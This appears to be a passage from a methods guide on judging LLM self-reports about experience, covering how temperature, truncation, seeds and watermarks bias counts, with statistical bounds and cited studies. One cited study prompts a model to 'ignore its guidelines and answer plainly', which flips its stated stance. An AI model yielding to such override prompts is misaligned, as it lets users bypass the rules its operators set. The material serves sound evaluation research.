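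A sweep can take only a few hours. *Reliability Under Randomness* collected 9,360 replies from three models in about three and a half hours on one graphics processor. It used greedy decoding and temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, with no top-k or top-p, and documented the number of runs at each setting. The replies were mostly short answers to arithmetic problems, and long self-reports would take more time.

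### Working back from a low temperature

Readers often have only a published count and a temperature. Suppose a model gave the same answer in 50 of 50 independent draws at T = 0.2. The lowest probability that would produce such a run at least 5% of the time is

0.05^(1/50) = 0.942

If fifty samples at T = 0.2 all give the same answer, the 95% lower bound for that answer's share at that temperature is 0.942. Converting this to T = 1 means turning it into odds, 0.942/0.058 or about 16.2, and raising the odds to the power 0.2. That gives odds of 1.75, or a probability of just under 64%. Fifty identical answers at T = 0.2 could therefore come from a model that gives a different answer more than a third of the time at T = 1.

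| Temperature of the 50 draws | Lower bound for the answer's share at T = 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 0.7 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 64% |
| 0.1 | 57% |
| 0 | none |

At T = 0, no calculation can recover the margin.

More draws at a low temperature help little. To show that an answer has a share of at least 90% at T = 1, a researcher needs 29 identical answers in a row when sampling at T = 1, but about 177,000 when sampling at T = 0.2.

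The calculation assumes a single two-way fork, no truncation and independent draws. If several wordings compete, it can misidentify the majority answer at T = 1. In the example with one denial and three affirmations, 91% of replies at T = 0.2 are denials. From that figure, the calculation infers a denial share of 62% at T = 1, but the true share is 40%. A temperature sweep can expose this error, but a published count at a single temperature can't.

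### When a claim never appears

A study may report that a model never claimed to have experiences. If the model makes such claims with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. Seeing no claims in 500 draws therefore suggests, with 95% confidence, a rate below about 0.6%. A bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000 draws.

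If an output never appears in n samples, a reader can't distinguish between probabilities far below 1/n. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of one in ten billion and one in a hundred billion billion. An output with either probability would almost certainly never appear in any feasible sample.

The bound applies to the distribution the researcher sampled from, which may not be the reference distribution. Suppose 500 replies reach the fork under a top-p of 0.95, and none continues with "do". The rule of three puts the rate of "do" below 0.6%, and under that top-p the rate is zero. But the network assigns "do" a probability of 2%. With truncation off and T = 1, the chance of 500 draws without a "do" would be about 1 in 24,000. More draws under the same top-p would only lower the bound further below 2%.

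Low temperature also weakens the bound, but a reader can correct for it. If a single choice between two tokens decides the stance, finding no claims in 500 draws at T = 0.5 is still consistent with a claim rate of about 7% at T = 1.

Probabilities can provide information about outputs that never appear in a sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measured the probabilities of telltale keywords across a set of queries and extrapolated from the highest ones to forecast how often harmful outputs would become likely, even when none had appeared in the evaluation. A similar method might estimate how unusual a question has to be before a model affirms having experiences, but it needs access to the model's probabilities.

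### Checking a closed model

Many commercial services now give users no way to change sampling settings, see log-probabilities or prefill the start of a response. Outsiders can still ask the question in many new chats, reword it, and repeat it on other dates and through other ways of accessing the model.

Asking the question repeatedly in new chats shows how often the deployed system gives each stance. Mixed answers are more informative than uniform ones. If 60 of 200 replies leave the question open, the model's own probabilities are probably divided, since a low temperature usually hides disagreement, though the company could also be sending users to different versions of the model. If all 200 replies are denials, the cause could be a model that strongly favors denial, a low temperature, truncation or a watermark, and repeating the question won't show which.

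Separate chats and seeds matter here too. Google Cloud uses a random seed by default, but its example code sets the seed to 5, so a researcher who copied that code could get fifty replies that are not independent.

Rewording a question can reveal a near tie that repetition would miss, because even under greedy decoding, a trivial change in wording could easily tip the answer the other way. If twenty trivial rewordings all produce denials, a near tie becomes less plausible, though the margin is still unknown.

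However, rewording a prompt also changes the question. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) collected 25 replies per prompt from the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. Asked "Are you conscious?", the model denied being conscious 23 times. When also told to answer in one word without hedging, it denied it 15 times and affirmed it 9 times. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it denied it only 6 times and affirmed it 19 times.

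The second prompt doesn't hint at which answer to choose, and none of the 25 original replies had hedged, so the drop from 23 denials to 15 is a good sign that the denial was fragile. With so few replies, the drop of 32 percentage points has a margin of error of about 22 points. The third prompt is a different request, because it implies that a denial would merely be following rules. Pooling the three would give 44 denials in 75 replies, but that average would depend on which questions happened to be in the study. Šekrst also found that leaving out the chat template, the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak, changed the self-descriptions more than any deliberate rewording did. Users of a chat app can't change those markers.

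Repeating the test on several dates can reveal a change in the system. But if denials rise from 70% in October to 95% in November, an outsider can't tell whether the company changed the model, the hidden instructions or the sampler. Stable results don't rule out a low temperature, which may have been in place all along. Spreading the replies over time also reduces the risk that they all share one watermark key.

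Comparing a model's answers in an app with its answers through an API has the same limits. If the answers disagree, the reason may be different settings or instructions. If they agree, the finding covers more of the ways people use the model, but the app and the API could use the same sampler.

Sometimes outsiders can also estimate the truncation rule. Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*, used prompts that should have many almost equally likely answers and counted how many different answers appeared. Comparing two such prompts can distinguish top-k from top-p, because top-k allows the same number of answers to both, whereas top-p allows more answers to the prompt with the wider spread. On open models with a secret k between 1 and 500, the estimates of k were off by 0.9 to 2.3 on average.

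When researchers asked ChatGPT to roll a twenty-sided die 115 times, only 14 of the 20 numbers came up. In 115 fair rolls, any given number has only a 0.3% chance of never appearing, so bad luck doesn't explain the six missing numbers. Using four prompts, the researchers estimated ChatGPT's top-p at between 0.74 and 0.86, with an average of 0.81. After "As for experience, I", a top-p of 0.81 would leave only "don't" and "can't" as possible next words.

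Ippolito and colleagues couldn't verify the ChatGPT figure because the model's probabilities were unknown, so they used versions of GPT-3 as a stand-in. A model may also give some faces of a die little probability regardless of the sampler. They add that stored replies, reused seeds or tests of different settings on different users could distort the results. Their data come from two releases in December 2022 and January 2023, so the figure isn't evidence about ChatGPT today. The method would also be harder to apply to a model that reasons first, since it may choose a number before the visible answer begins.

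### What a report should state

A reader can judge a firm self-report only if the researchers give enough detail. At a minimum, they should state:

- the model's exact version, the access route and the dates
- the full prompt, including any system instructions and chat template, and whether the model reasoned first
- the temperature, top-k, top-p, min-p and penalties, with a note on which were set, left at a default or unknown, and any evidence that they took effect
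- the serving software and the order in which it applies temperature and truncation, if known
- the number of replies, and whether they came from separate chats with separate seeds and no watermark
- the rule for sorting replies into stances, and the count for each stance
- a confidence interval, and whether it describes the reference distribution or only the system as sampled.

Suppose a paper reports that a model denied experience in 50 of 50 trials. If the researchers ran an open-weight model at T = 1, with truncation and watermarking off and a different seed for each request, they can say with 95% confidence that the model denies having experiences in at least 94% of its replies to that prompt. In that case the sampler did not produce the conviction, although other stances could still make up as much as 6% of replies.

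Now suppose they used T = 0.2 and then a top-p of 0.95. If a single choice between two tokens decides the stance, the lower bound on the probability of denial at T = 1 falls to 64%. A model with a 65/35 split in favor of denial would produce a denial in every trial, because the temperature raises the probability of denial to 96% and top-p then removes the alternative. If the other answers are spread over many wordings, denial might not be the majority stance at T = 1. The researchers should report the 50 denials as a result for these settings and repeat the test at T = 1 without truncation.

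Finally, suppose they collected the replies from a chat app in one afternoon, without knowing its settings. The 94% bound then applies only to the app, and only if the replies were independent, which a shared watermark key could prevent. They can report that the app denied having experiences in all 50 new chats that day, but they can't use this result to estimate a figure for the model's own distribution.
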